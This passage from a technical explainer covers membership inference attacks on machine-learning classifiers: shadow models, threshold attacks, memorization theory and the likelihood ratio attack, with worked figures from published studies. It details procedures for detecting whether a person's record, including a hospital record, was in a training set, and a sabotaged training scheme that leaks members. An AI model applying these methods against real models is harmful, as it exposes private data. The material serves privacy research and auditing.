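The most ambitious method uses the target itself to generate the data. The attacker needs to know only the format of a record, for example that it consists of 600 yes-or-no answers about which products a shopper bought. The idea is that records which the target classifies confidently probably resemble its training data. To find such a record for a given shopping style, the attacker proceeds by hill climbing, a search that keeps only changes that don't make things worse:

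1. Fill in all 600 answers at random and query the target for its confidence in the chosen style.
2. Change 128 randomly selected answers and query again. Keep the new version if the confidence is at least as high, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
3. After about ten rejections in a row, halve the number of answers to change, down to a minimum of four. The search then makes smaller and smaller adjustments.
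4. Once the chosen style is the target's top prediction, with a confidence above 0.2, add the record to the shadow data with a probability equal to that confidence. Otherwise keep searching.

The finished records had an average confidence of 0.24, compared with 0.01 if confidence were spread evenly across the 100 styles. Each record took 156 queries on average, so the 30,000 records that Shokri and colleagues generated took about 4.7 million queries. This would be expensive if the service charged per query, and the provider might also notice. The search also has to find plausible records by chance, so it may fail if the inputs are high-resolution photographs.

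An attack model trained on such data has to learn the subtle difference between records that a shadow model trained on and similar records that it didn't. It can't rely on high confidence alone, because the target model assigned high confidence to all the synthetic records, including those the attacker held out from the shadow models.

The second method needs the marginal distribution of each feature, which is how common each of its values is in the population. If 30% of shoppers buy coffee and 10% buy cat food, the attacker generates each synthetic shopper by including coffee with a probability of 30% and, independently, cat food with a probability of 10%. The synthetic shoppers buy each product at the right rate but in unrealistic combinations, because the method ignores which products people tend to buy together.

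The third method uses real but inaccurate data. Shokri and colleagues simulated this with records of where people in Bangkok had checked in on the social network Foursquare, altering 10% or 20% of the features in the shadow data. With this method or the one based on marginals, the attacker queries the target only to test a record, and one query per record is enough.

### What the attack achieved

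Besides the models from Google and Amazon, Shokri and colleagues attacked neural networks that they trained themselves. For most datasets, the target trained on 10,000 records. They used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset, and tested each attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would give a precision of 0.5. These are the results for the Google-built models:

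| Data | Classes | Shadow models | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 100 | 20 | 0.935 |
| Purchases | 50 | 20 | 0.860 |
| Purchases | 20 | 20 | 0.590 |
| Purchases | 10 | 20 | 0.550 |
| Purchases | 2 | 20 | 0.505 |
| Locations in Bangkok | 30 | 60 | 0.678 |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 10 | 0.657 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 50 | 0.517 |
| Census income (Adult) | 2 | 20 | 0.503 |

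The five purchase tasks use the same shopping records, divided into different numbers of styles. The attack was very precise with 100 styles and no better than guessing with two. It also failed on the census data and nearly failed on the handwritten digits.

The hospital data is the most sensitive of these datasets. Its records include diagnoses such as schizophrenia and causes of injury such as drug misuse. The target model predicted which of 100 common procedures a patient had. The attack's overall precision was 0.657, but it was above 0.7 for half of the procedures and above 0.85 for more than 20.

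With 100 shopping styles, the attack's median precision across styles was 0.94 against the Google-built model and 0.74 against one built by Amazon's service with default settings. Changing two of Amazon's settings raised it to 0.84. Against the locally trained image classifiers, it was between 0.71 and 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.97 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

The introduction to the paper calls some of these figures accuracy, including the medians of 94% and 74%. Accuracy counts every missed member as an error, but precision ignores them. The difference matters most for the experiments on shadow data, because Shokri and colleagues report both precision and recall for them. With equal numbers of members and non-members, these two figures determine the false-positive rate, which is recall × (1 − precision) / precision, and therefore also the accuracy. For the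 Google-built model with 100 shopping styles, the results are as follows, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

| Shadow data | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.935 | 0.994 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Generated by querying the target | 0.896 | 0.526 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Sampled from marginals | 0.795 | 0.991 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

The introduction says that the attack was 90% accurate with fully synthetic data, but that figure is its precision using records generated by querying the target. The attack's accuracy was about 73%, because it missed almost half of the members. The cruder method of sampling from marginals was more accurate, although it wrongly labeled about a quarter of the non-members as members. With real data, however, the attack was more accurate than the introduction suggests.

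Precision fell below 0.1 for a few shopping styles when the shadow data came from querying the target. Shokri and colleagues explain that the target was trained on too few examples of these styles to classify any record with high confidence, so the search couldn't find good shadow data. But each of these styles made up less than 0.6% of the training data, so they can't account for most of the members the attack missed.

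The attack's results are a poor guide to how much a well-trained model leaks, because the models it targeted were often wrong on new data. The Google-built model for 100 shopping styles classified only 66% of new shoppers correctly, and the largest CIFAR-100 network classified only about 20% of new images correctly. Jebreel and Sánchez used the same shopping data to train networks that classified about 94.9% of new shoppers correctly, probably in large part because each trained on about half of the 197,324 available records rather than 10,000. Even LiRA, a much stronger attack, had an AUC of only 0.70 against these networks.

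### Do similar models behave alike?

The attack assumes that similar models trained on similar data with the same service behave similarly, a premise Shokri and colleagues state explicitly. If the shadow models responded to their members differently from how the target responds to its own, the attack model would learn the wrong pattern.

In their experiment with inaccurate location data, precision was 0.678 with real shadow data, 0.666 with 10% of the features altered and 0.613 with 20% altered, while recall stayed close to 1. In *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018) also found that errors in the shadow data weakened the attack only slightly. Errors in the record being tested mattered more, so an attacker with limited time should focus on getting that record right.

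Truex and colleagues then tested whether the shadow model has to be the same type of model as the target. They used four types:

- a decision tree, which sorts records by a series of questions about their features
- k-nearest neighbors, which classifies a record by looking up the most similar training records
- logistic regression, which adds up weighted features
- naive Bayes, which treats every feature as independent evidence

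The table gives the attack's accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, with logistic regression as the attack model.

| Target | Tree as shadow | Neighbors as shadow | Logistic as shadow | Bayes as shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 90.4 | 90.1 | 88.8 | 67.0 |
| k-nearest neighbors | 51.7 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 55.6 |
| Logistic regression | 50.0 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 50.5 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.3 |

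Truex and colleagues conclude that the shadow model need not be the same type as the target. On five of their seven datasets, the most accurate combination used a shadow model of a different type, but using the target's own type throughout was never more than 0.16 percentage points worse. Their CIFAR-10 results are a good reason to match the types if possible. When the target was k-nearest neighbors or logistic regression, a matching shadow model worked best with all four types of attack model, and a decision tree shadow model made the attack little better than guessing. A decision tree can fit its training records almost perfectly, so an attack model trained on a tree's outputs probably learns to associate membership with more extreme confidence than a logistic regression gives its members. When the target is a decision tree, most mismatches barely weaken the attack because the tree leaks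 so much.

Neural networks of different designs resemble each other more than a decision tree resembles a logistic regression. In *Membership-Doctor* (2022), an attack on a classifier of places scored 0.954 when the shadow model had the target's design and 0.947 when it had another. Attacks that must avoid nearly all false positives can be more sensitive to a difference in design. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) measured LiRA's precision at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It found that using a shadow model from the same family of networks reduced precision very little, but using one from a different family could reduce it a lot. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) changed the network design, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the amount of training data together, and every attack it tested got worse.

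Shadow models can behave differently from the target even when they are trained the same way. Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 CIFAR-10 models identically, treated each in turn as the target, and used the others to set LiRA's threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The actual rate averaged 0.101% for badly overfitted models. For models with stronger measures against overfitting, it averaged 0.189% and varied greatly between targets. A variant of LiRA that assumes the same spread of outputs for every record stayed at 0.103% on these models. The assumption that shadow models behave like the target therefore seems to hold best for the models that leak most. When members and non-members get similar outputs, small differences between the shadow models and the target matter more.

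### Attacking with fewer assumptions

The original attack requires several shadow models, suitable data, and either knowledge of how to build the models like the target or access to the same service. Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ML-Leaks*, removed these requirements one at a time to see how much worse the attack became. The table shows some of their results, with precision first and recall second.

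| What the attacker gives up | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but one shadow model | CIFAR-100 network | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Knowing the network's size | Purchases network | 0.89, 0.86 | 0.82, 0.80 |
| Knowing the type of model | Purchases random forest | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| Data like the target's | Google-built purchases model | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.80, 0.78 |
| Data like the target's | Google-built location model | 0.89, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.82 |

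These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Shokri and colleagues. On location data, using the same Google service, the simplified attack had a precision of 0.89, while theirs had 0.678. The two groups divided the data differently, which may explain some of the gap. Google withdrew the service in 2018, so nobody can repeat the experiments on it.

Salem and colleagues replaced 10 shadow models and 100 attack models with one of each. They gave the attack model only the three highest confidences in the prediction vector, in descending order and without their class labels. Using up to ten shadow models made no significant difference. This makes sense because a single shadow model already provides thousands of labeled outputs, and the attack model has only a simple pattern to learn from them. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) similarly concludes that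 the signal comes from statistical differences between outputs on members and non-members rather than from a sophisticated attack model.

Yet *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) says that effective attacks typically need many shadow models. The two claims are about different kinds of attack. LiRA estimates how models respond to a record when they have and haven't trained on it, and each shadow model provides only one example of one of those cases. Jebreel and Sánchez needed about 29 hours to train their 256 CIFAR-10 models, compared with seven minutes for a single target model. The simplified attack avoids this training time by not comparing the two cases for each record.

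The simplification weakened the attack only slightly, partly because some of the targets were easy to attack. The CIFAR-100 network classified all its training images correctly but only 22% of new ones. On the census data, where accuracy on training and new records differed by two percentage points, the attack's precision and recall were both around 0.5.

The attack still works fairly well if the attacker knows that the target is a neural network but not how large it is. The table gives the result for a shadow network whose size and training settings were double the target's. A network with settings half the target's did better, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83.

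Not knowing the target's model type at all is a bigger problem. Salem and colleagues first picked an arbitrary type for the shadow model, such as a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) when the target was a neural network, and got poor results. They then trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on the same data, and pooled the outputs of all three to train one attack model. Pooling didn't noticeably weaken the attack when the target was a logistic regression or a neural network, and weakened it only a little when the target was a random forest. Because the pool always included the target's own type, the experiment shows that an attacker needn't know which of several likely types the owner chose, but not how well the attack works if the owner chose a type outside the pool.

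*ML-Leaks* shows that the shadow data can come from a different field than the target's data. In one test, the shadow model sorted newsgroup posts by topic, and the target was a CIFAR-100 image classifier. The resulting attack model identified members of the target's training set with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. In one case, unrelated data gave higher precision than similar data. Against the newsgroup classifier, shopping records gave a precision of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for other newsgroup posts. Using unrelated data also spares the attacker the millions of queries needed to generate records from the target.

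A shadow model of this kind can't imitate the target, because it performs a different task. The attack model only learns from it what an overconfident prediction looks like. Salem and colleagues plotted the three highest confidence scores for members and non-members of several models. For the newsgroup and CIFAR-100 models, members of both fell into one cluster and non-members into another, so the same dividing line worked for both models. The models trained on handwritten digits and on shopping records with ten styles showed no clear clusters, and the attack didn't transfer between them.

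Later experiments found that attacks can become much less accurate when the shadow models train on data from a different source than the target's. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) used CINIC-10, which combines images from CIFAR-10 with ImageNet images of the same ten classes. When the target trained on the ImageNet part and the shadow models on the CIFAR-10 part, all the individual attacks did significantly worse than when both drew on the whole of CINIC-10.

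Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, studied a harder case, in which the attacker has no examples of the record's class. Their motivating example was auditors who want to check whether a model was trained on images of child sexual abuse, but cannot legally collect such images to train shadow models. To simulate this with harmless data, they divided CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes and withheld one at a time from LiRA's shadow models. On the withheld class, LiRA found on average only 1.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 1% for random guessing.

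A shadow model that has never seen a class assigns that class almost zero confidence. By comparison, almost any confidence from the target looks like evidence of membership, even for a non-member. The attack in *ML-Leaks* avoids this problem because it does not estimate how confident a model should be about a particular record. It relies only on general overconfidence, which was easy to detect in a network that misclassified 78% of new images.

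Thaker and colleagues had more success with quantile regression, which needs no shadow models. The attacker queries the target with known non-members and trains a single model to predict, from a record's content, the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. Some of what this model learns about one class carries over to others. The attack found 3.8% of members on average at the same false-positive rate, which is still a small share but nearly three times LiRA's.

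Some attacks don't use a shadow model. The simplest attack in *ML-Leaks* applies a threshold to the target model's highest confidence score, so the attacker doesn't need to know the record's true class. Its AUC was above 0.8 on several datasets. After setting a threshold, Salem and colleagues found it only slightly worse than the attacks that use a shadow model, mainly in precision. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes shadow models as unnecessary when the attacker has a well-tuned threshold.

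Choosing the threshold is the hard part when the attacker has no known members. No fixed value, such as 0.5, worked on every dataset. Salem and colleagues queried the target with 1,000 random inputs, such as images made of random pixels or shopping records filled in by coin flips. They assumed that the target's confidence on these inputs would resemble its confidence on non-members, and set the threshold at the confidence that only 10% of the random inputs exceeded. The assumption held up well for CIFAR-100, but the attack did poorly on shopping records with ten styles. They didn't test the method on the newsgroup and census data, for which they had no obvious way to generate random inputs.

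Even a perfectly tuned threshold works only if the target model assigns higher confidence to members than to non-members. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found that deep networks often give similar outputs for correctly classified records, whether or not those records were in the training data.

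## Why models behave differently on their training data

Membership inference works only if the target model behaves differently on members than on non-members. Three explanations are easy to confuse. Overfitting is a property of the whole model, which does better on average on members than on new records. Memorization concerns a single record, which the model gets right only because it trained on that record. Influence is the effect of one training record on the model's prediction for any record, including other people's. (Yeom and colleagues use "influence" differently, for the effect of an input feature such as genotype on the output.) The three are mathematically related, but a model that barely overfits can still have memorized some records completely.

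### An attack that uses only the gap

Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough for an attack to work. If the loss on any record lies between 0 and some maximum B, the attacker computes the target model's loss on the candidate record and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Averaged over non-members, the chance of the answer "non-member" is the expected loss on fresh records divided by B.
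2. Averaged over members, it is the expected loss on training records divided by B.
3. The membership advantage, TPR minus FPR, equals the chance in step 1 minus the chance in step 2.

Therefore:

advantage = (expected loss on fresh records − expected loss on training records) / B

The numerator is the generalization gap. For a classifier, the simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so B is 1. The attacker then calls a record a member exactly when the model classifies it correctly, and the advantage equals the gap in accuracy.

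The Google-built model for 100 shopping styles had an accuracy of 0.999 on its training records and 0.659 on others. An attack that labels a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly therefore catches nearly every member but also mislabels 65.9% of non-members. Its advantage is 0.34, so it is right 67% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members, with a precision of only 0.60. The shadow model attack had a precision of 0.935 and an advantage of about 0.92 on the same model, so it must have used more than whether the model's prediction was correct.

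The table makes the same comparison for other Google-built models that Shokri and colleagues attacked. The fourth column is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Precision using correctness alone | Precision of shadow attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, 100 styles | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.603 | 0.935 |
| Purchases, 50 styles | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.591 | 0.860 |
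| Purchases, 20 styles | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.561 | 0.590 |
| Purchases, 2 styles | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Texas hospital stays | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.564 | 0.657 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.515 | 0.517 |
| Census income | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.502 | 0.503 |

The shadow models barely helped the attacker on the digits, the census data and the two-style task, but they helped a lot with 50 or 100 styles. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to retain more detail about its training data, and that its longer prediction vector gives the attacker more information.

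The theorem gives the advantage of one attacker, and a better attacker can exceed it. In the earlier table of ten invented records, the average confidence was 0.862 for members and 0.606 for non-members. If the loss is one minus the confidence, the attack in the proof has an advantage of about 0.26. Applying a threshold of 0.90 to the same confidences gave an advantage of 0.40.

A threshold on the loss can come close to the precision of the shadow model attack. Yeom and colleagues classified a record as a training member if its loss was below the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. Their attack needed one query per record and no shadow models. Its precision was 0.694 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the shadow model attack, and 0.874 on CIFAR-100, compared with over 0.99.

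### Leakage without overfitting

A model can also leak its members without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues prove this by imagining a dishonest supplier of training software who shares k secret keys with an attacker:

1. For every training input, the software uses each key to generate a decoy, which is a random-looking input with a random-looking label.
2. It trains the model on the real records and the decoys together.
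3. To test a candidate, the attacker generates the candidate's decoys with the same keys and queries the model on them. If the model returns the expected label every time, the attacker answers "member".

With ten classes and three keys, a non-member passes by luck about once in a thousand tries. In general the advantage is 1 − μ − 2^(−mk), where 2^m is the number of possible labels and μ is the tiny chance that a fresh draw from the population is already in the dataset. Ordinary inputs almost never coincide with a decoy, so the generalization gap barely changes. (The formal proof attaches the decoy answers to a finished model, which guarantees that it returns them correctly.)

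Neural networks had enough capacity for the decoys. In experiments with three keys, the larger networks gave the attacker an advantage of at least 0.9 on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The accuracy gap was below 0.02 for the digit models and at least 0.8 for the CIFAR-100 models. Adding the decoys lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points.

This shows that a small gap does not prove privacy, but it relies on sabotaged training. Shokri and colleagues compared three honestly trained classifiers of the same shopping records. Google's model leaked the most, although its accuracy gap of 34 points was the smallest. Amazon's two models had gaps of 47 and 50 points, and the one with the larger gap leaked more. The researchers conclude that overfitting predicts leakage only among models of the same type.

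However, all three models overfitted badly, so the comparison can't show that an honestly trained model with no gap between training and test accuracy would leak. The comparison may also reflect the limits of accuracy as a measure, since models with similar accuracy gaps can differ widely in confidence. Finding leakage that an average hides requires looking at individual records.

### Memorization of a single record

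Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a training algorithm memorizes the label y of a record with input x:

memorization = P(f(x) = y when D includes the record) − P(f(x) = y when D leaves it out)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. For example, if 95 of 100 models trained with a photograph classify it correctly, but only 20 of 100 trained without it do, its memorization score is 0.75. Versions of this comparison, including one for language models, are called counterfactual memorization. The influence of one record on another is the same difference, with the second record's input and label in place of x and y.

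The memorization score equals the advantage of an attack that calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. For this photograph, the attack has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20%, so its advantage is 0.75. Feldman also shows that the average score over a dataset equals the expected accuracy gap, apart from a negligible correction for training on one record fewer.

The gap therefore determines the average amount of memorization but not how it is spread across records. A model trained on 50,000 records with a gap of one percentage point might have memorized every label slightly, or 500 labels completely and the rest not at all. In the second case, the people behind those 500 records would be badly exposed even though the model hardly overfits.

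A record with a score of zero can still be vulnerable, because training on it can raise the model's confidence without changing its prediction, and an attacker who sees the confidence can detect the difference.

### Why accurate models may have to memorize

Memorization looks like a defect that better training could remove. Feldman argues that on many kinds of data it is necessary for the best accuracy. The argument has five premises:

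1. Each class is a mixture of distinct groups. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species, some close up and some in foliage or against the sky.
2. The frequencies of these groups have a long tail. Each rare group is a tiny part of the population, but together they make up a substantial part. A dataset therefore contains many singletons, records that are the only example of their group.
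3. The algorithm can't work out a singleton's label from the other records, so it can only get the label right by memorizing it.
4. Memorizing a singleton also improves predictions for the rest of its group. In a dataset of n records, this reduces the overall error by around 1/n if the group makes up about 1/n of the population. If the group is far rarer, the benefit is negligible.
5. One example isn't enough to tell whether its group is merely uncommon or so rare that it will hardly ever appear again.

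An algorithm that refuses to memorize the useless singletons will therefore also miss useful ones. Feldman's theorem puts a price on this. The model's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ for every singleton it gets wrong, where τ is the expected frequency of a group that appeared exactly once in the dataset:

τ = average of α²(1 − α)^(n−1) / average of α(1 − α)^(n−1)

The averages are over the possible group frequencies α. The chance that a group appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ is an average frequency that gives more weight to groups likely to appear only once.

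Feldman considers n = 50,000 records drawn from 50,000 groups that follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the records are singletons, meaning the only record from their group, and the expected frequency of such a group, τ, is about 0.47/n. A model that guesses the singletons' labels among ten equally common classes gets 90% of them wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

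How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring singletons depends on how frequent the rare groups are. If every group is either common or far rarer than 1/n, nearly all singletons are useless, and ignoring them barely reduces accuracy. The argument for memorizing singletons also holds when some records are mislabeled, as long as errors are infrequent, because a singleton's label is then still the best available guess. In a common group, the other examples reveal the correct label, so memorizing a wrong one is unnecessary and can reduce accuracy.

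### Testing the long-tail argument

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for these useful singletons in real data. Retraining a network without each record in turn would have taken millions of runs, so they instead trained networks on random 70% subsets of the data, 4,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Because each image was in some subsets and missing from others, they could use the same networks to score every image.

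About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of randomly chosen images. Many of the highest-scoring images were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled.

In a more specific test, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorized training image substantially improved accuracy on one test image of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 of its 10,000 test images, and 774 of those test images depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs reduced accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. This is strong evidence that memorizing one image can help a model classify a similar one.

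Some of the benefit comes from how people collected the images. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of pairs were below that level. The handwritten digits, which vary much less, yielded only 35 pairs.

The experiment also leaves most memorization unexplained. More than 18,000 CIFAR-100 training images had scores above 0.25, and at most 1,015 of them appeared in the pairs. This is consistent with the theory, because an algorithm has to memorize useless records along with useful ones, and a test set of 10,000 images can't represent every rare group. But it makes necessary memorization hard to distinguish from memorization that a better algorithm might avoid.

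An earlier experiment by Arpit and colleagues seemed to contradict the theory. They used regularization, a family of methods that discourage overfitting, to make networks worse at fitting random labels, and found that accuracy on real labels fell only slightly. They concluded that learning doesn't require memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on test data, so they had memorized many labels. In the two cases where regularization left some training labels unfitted, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

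The reply is convincing about that experiment, but how far the theory applies remains open. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether the theoretical results hold for more typical datasets, and notes that memorizing can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

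If the theory is right, limiting memorization reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups. A hospital would then face a hard choice between accuracy and privacy for patients with unusual conditions, since their records are both the most useful to the model and the most exposed by it.

### Exposure depends on the other records

*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) supports the idea that rare records are more exposed to attack. It examined models that don't overfit and found that the vulnerable records were outliers, far from the center of their class. An obvious defense is to remove such records before training the final model.

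In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and used LiRA to measure how exposed each image was. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the procedure with the other 45,000.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally identified 1.5% of all members, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 images that were to be kept. Removing the others should therefore have reduced the rate to 0.1%, but after retraining it was 0.6%, because many images that had been safe were now exposed.

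Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations:

- Measurement noise was tiny. Two separate sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
- The smaller dataset wasn't the cause, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before.
- Removing outliers might have freed capacity for memorizing other images. But when they filled the space with 5,000 randomly labeled images from CIFAR-100, the remaining CIFAR-10 images were still exposed.
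- The effect persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicates from the dataset.

One explanation is that an image is an outlier only relative to the rest of the data. A few unusual images can hide a similar one from the attack, because the model learns much the same thing from them whether or not it trains on that one. For ten images whose exposure rose sharply, removing all 5,000 outliers increased the attack's advantage from 0.42 to 0.80 on average. Removing only the 25 images that most affected each one produced more than half of that increase. For ten randomly chosen images, removing 25 others raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42.

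A record's influence on a model can therefore affect other people's privacy. If a company deletes one person's data on request and retrains its model without it, a similar person whose data remains may become easier to detect. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by choosing which records to have deleted. The results of a privacy test also apply only to the exact dataset used, so someone who was safe at the time of the test may not be safe after other people's records are deleted.

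### Robust training

Some training methods that protect a model against a different attack also increase leakage. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. A common defense is to find, during training, the small changes to each training image that most increase the loss, and to train on the altered images.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defenses of this general kind and found that all six increased membership leakage. The table shows their results for three of the defenses on CIFAR-10, where each pixel value in an image could be altered by at most 8 on a 0-to-255 scale. The last column gives the advantage of the better of two confidence-threshold attacks, one using the original image and one using an altered version.

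| Training method | Accuracy, training / test | Accuracy on altered images, training / test | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% / 95.0% | 0% / 0% | 0.15 |
| Projected gradient descent | 100% / 87.3% | 96.1% / 46.6% | 0.51 |
| Distributional | 100% / 90.1% | 40.6% / 25.9% | 0.34 |
| Difference-based | 99.5% / 88.0% | 76.1% / 46.5% | 0.34 |

With projected gradient descent, the accuracy gap is about 13 points on ordinary images, far too small to explain an advantage of 0.51, but it is 49.5 points on altered images. By the same reasoning as in the proof above, an attacker who alters an image and checks whether the model still classifies it correctly has an advantage of about 0.49. The model resists small changes to its training images but not to other images, so its robustness overfits much more than its accuracy does.

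Song and colleagues also attribute the leakage to each training image's influence on the model. Ordinary training aims to make the model classify each training image correctly, while robust training aims to do the same for every slightly altered version of the image. Under robust training, each image therefore affects the model's behavior over a larger region of possible inputs, which makes its presence in the training data easier to detect.

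On face photographs, the advantage rose from 0.12 to as much as 0.38 with the three methods in the table, and even more with a method that gives a mathematical guarantee of robustness. On small pictures of clothing, difference-based training raised it only from 0.14 to 0.18. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the problem as a general trade-off between robustness and privacy that affects defenses with and without such guarantees.

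## Membership inference as a statistical test

Training on a record can change a model's output on that record a lot or hardly at all. An attack that applies the same threshold to every record ignores this difference. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini and colleagues instead ran a separate statistical test for each record, in an attack called the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, LiRA was still the main benchmark for new attacks in September 2026.

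### Two distributions of models

The attacker has to decide which of two distributions of models the target model f came from. The first consists of the models produced by repeatedly drawing a dataset at random from the population, adding a particular record, such as a patient's file, and training on the result. These models differ because the other records and the random seed differ. The second is produced in the same way but without the file.

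Deciding whether a model f was trained with a particular record is a standard problem in statistics. The attacker computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting f when training with the record divided by the probability of getting f when training without it, and answers "member" if the ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, no other test with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate.

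Suppose a model's output on a record can only be low, medium or high. Models trained without the record give these outputs 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, and models trained with it give them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. An attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 5% can answer "member" whenever the output is high, which gives a true-positive rate of 50%. Answering "member" for one in five medium outputs instead would give the same false-positive rate but a true-positive rate of only 6%. The likelihood ratio, which is an output's probability with the record in training divided by its probability without it, is 10 for a high output and 1.2 for a medium one, so high outputs give a much higher true-positive rate for the same false-positive rate.

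### From a whole model to one number

No formula gives the full ratio for a neural network, because calculating it would require the probability that training ends at one exact setting of perhaps millions of parameters. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace f with a single number, its loss on the target record. The attacker can get this number with one query, and can train shadow models with and without the record to see which values are typical in each case.

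The lemma still applies to this smaller problem. If the attacker knows how the loss is distributed when the record was in the training set and when it was not, the likelihood ratio gives the best test that uses the loss alone. Sablayrolles et al. and Suri et al. disagree about whether a test that used all the parameters would do better.

A few hundred shadow models are too few to trace the two distributions in detail. An attacker who counted how many of 256 shadow models had a lower loss than the target couldn't aim for a false-positive rate below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues instead assume that both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), so a mean and a standard deviation describe each one completely. The attacker can then estimate the probability of rare values that no shadow model produced, though the estimate may be inaccurate if the distributions aren't close to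 Gaussian.

Confidence values aren't bell-shaped, because they can't go below 0 or above 1 and tend to pile up near those limits. The loss isn't bell-shaped either. Carlini and colleagues therefore convert the confidence p in the true label to its logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A confidence of 0.5 has a logit of 0, while 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 have logits of about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. The logit has no upper or lower limit, and in their experiments its distribution was close to Gaussian. A computer may round a confidence p that is very close to 1 up to exactly 1, which makes 1 − p zero and the logit impossible to compute. They avoid this by calculating 1 − p as the sum of the probabilities of all the other classes, which requires access to the whole prediction vector.

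### The same output for two records

Suppose the target model has a confidence of 0.995 in the true label of two different records. The logit is 5.293 for both.

One of the records is hard to classify. Shadow models trained without it have an average logit of 3, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.95. Those trained with it have an average of 6, or about 0.998. The standard deviation is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is:

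exp[(5.293 − 3)²/2 − (5.293 − 6)²/2] ≈ 10.8

The other record is easy. Shadow models have an average logit of 5.2 without it and 5.5 with it, again with a standard deviation of 1:

exp[(5.293 − 5.2)²/2 − (5.293 − 5.5)²/2] ≈ 0.98

The target's output on the hard record is therefore almost eleven times as likely if the model trained on that record as if it did not. For the easy record, the output is almost equally likely either way. A loss threshold would treat the two records alike, because the loss is 0.005 for both.

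The ratio depends on the spread of the logits as well as their means. If the standard deviation for the hard record were 3 instead of 1, the ratio would fall from 10.8 to 1.3, because shadow models trained without the record would often produce a logit that high by chance.

*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives limits on how well likelihood-ratio attacks can work. The attacker's advantage grows with the model's overconfidence and shrinks when the data is inherently unpredictable or when the training set is small enough that models trained on different samples vary a lot. The analysis covers attackers who see the whole prediction vector, only the confidence in the true label (as in LiRA), or only a list of the labels whose confidence exceeds a cutoff. The whole vector gives the attacker the most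 information.

### The online and offline attacks

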